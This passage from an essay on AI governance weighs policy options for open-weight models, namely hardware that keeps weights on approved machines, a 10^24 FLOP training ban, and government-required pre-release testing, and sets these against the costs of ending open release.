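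One way to make the upstream control last is to stop the weights from leaving approved machines. The same paper describes secure chips that would keep a model within a group of such machines, so that nobody could fine-tune it elsewhere. This would also end open release for the models it covered. Researchers could no longer examine them independently, users could no longer run them privately offline, and the few companies that own large clusters would hold more power. Tse and colleagues consider these benefits of open release important enough to keep it as the normal outcome for models that pass their tests.

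Scher and colleagues would intervene earlier, by banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They estimate that gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24, so the limit would have prevented both, but both models are already public.

Monitoring could still help before future models are released. Training gpt-oss-120b took more than a million times as many operations as the example run, enough for a government to know about it beforehand. A government that knows who is training such a model could require worst-case tests before the developer publishes it. It would deal with a few dozen developers instead of millions of card owners. But the requirement would have to apply in every country with a developer near the frontier, because one untested release would give home users everywhere a new base model to fine-tune.
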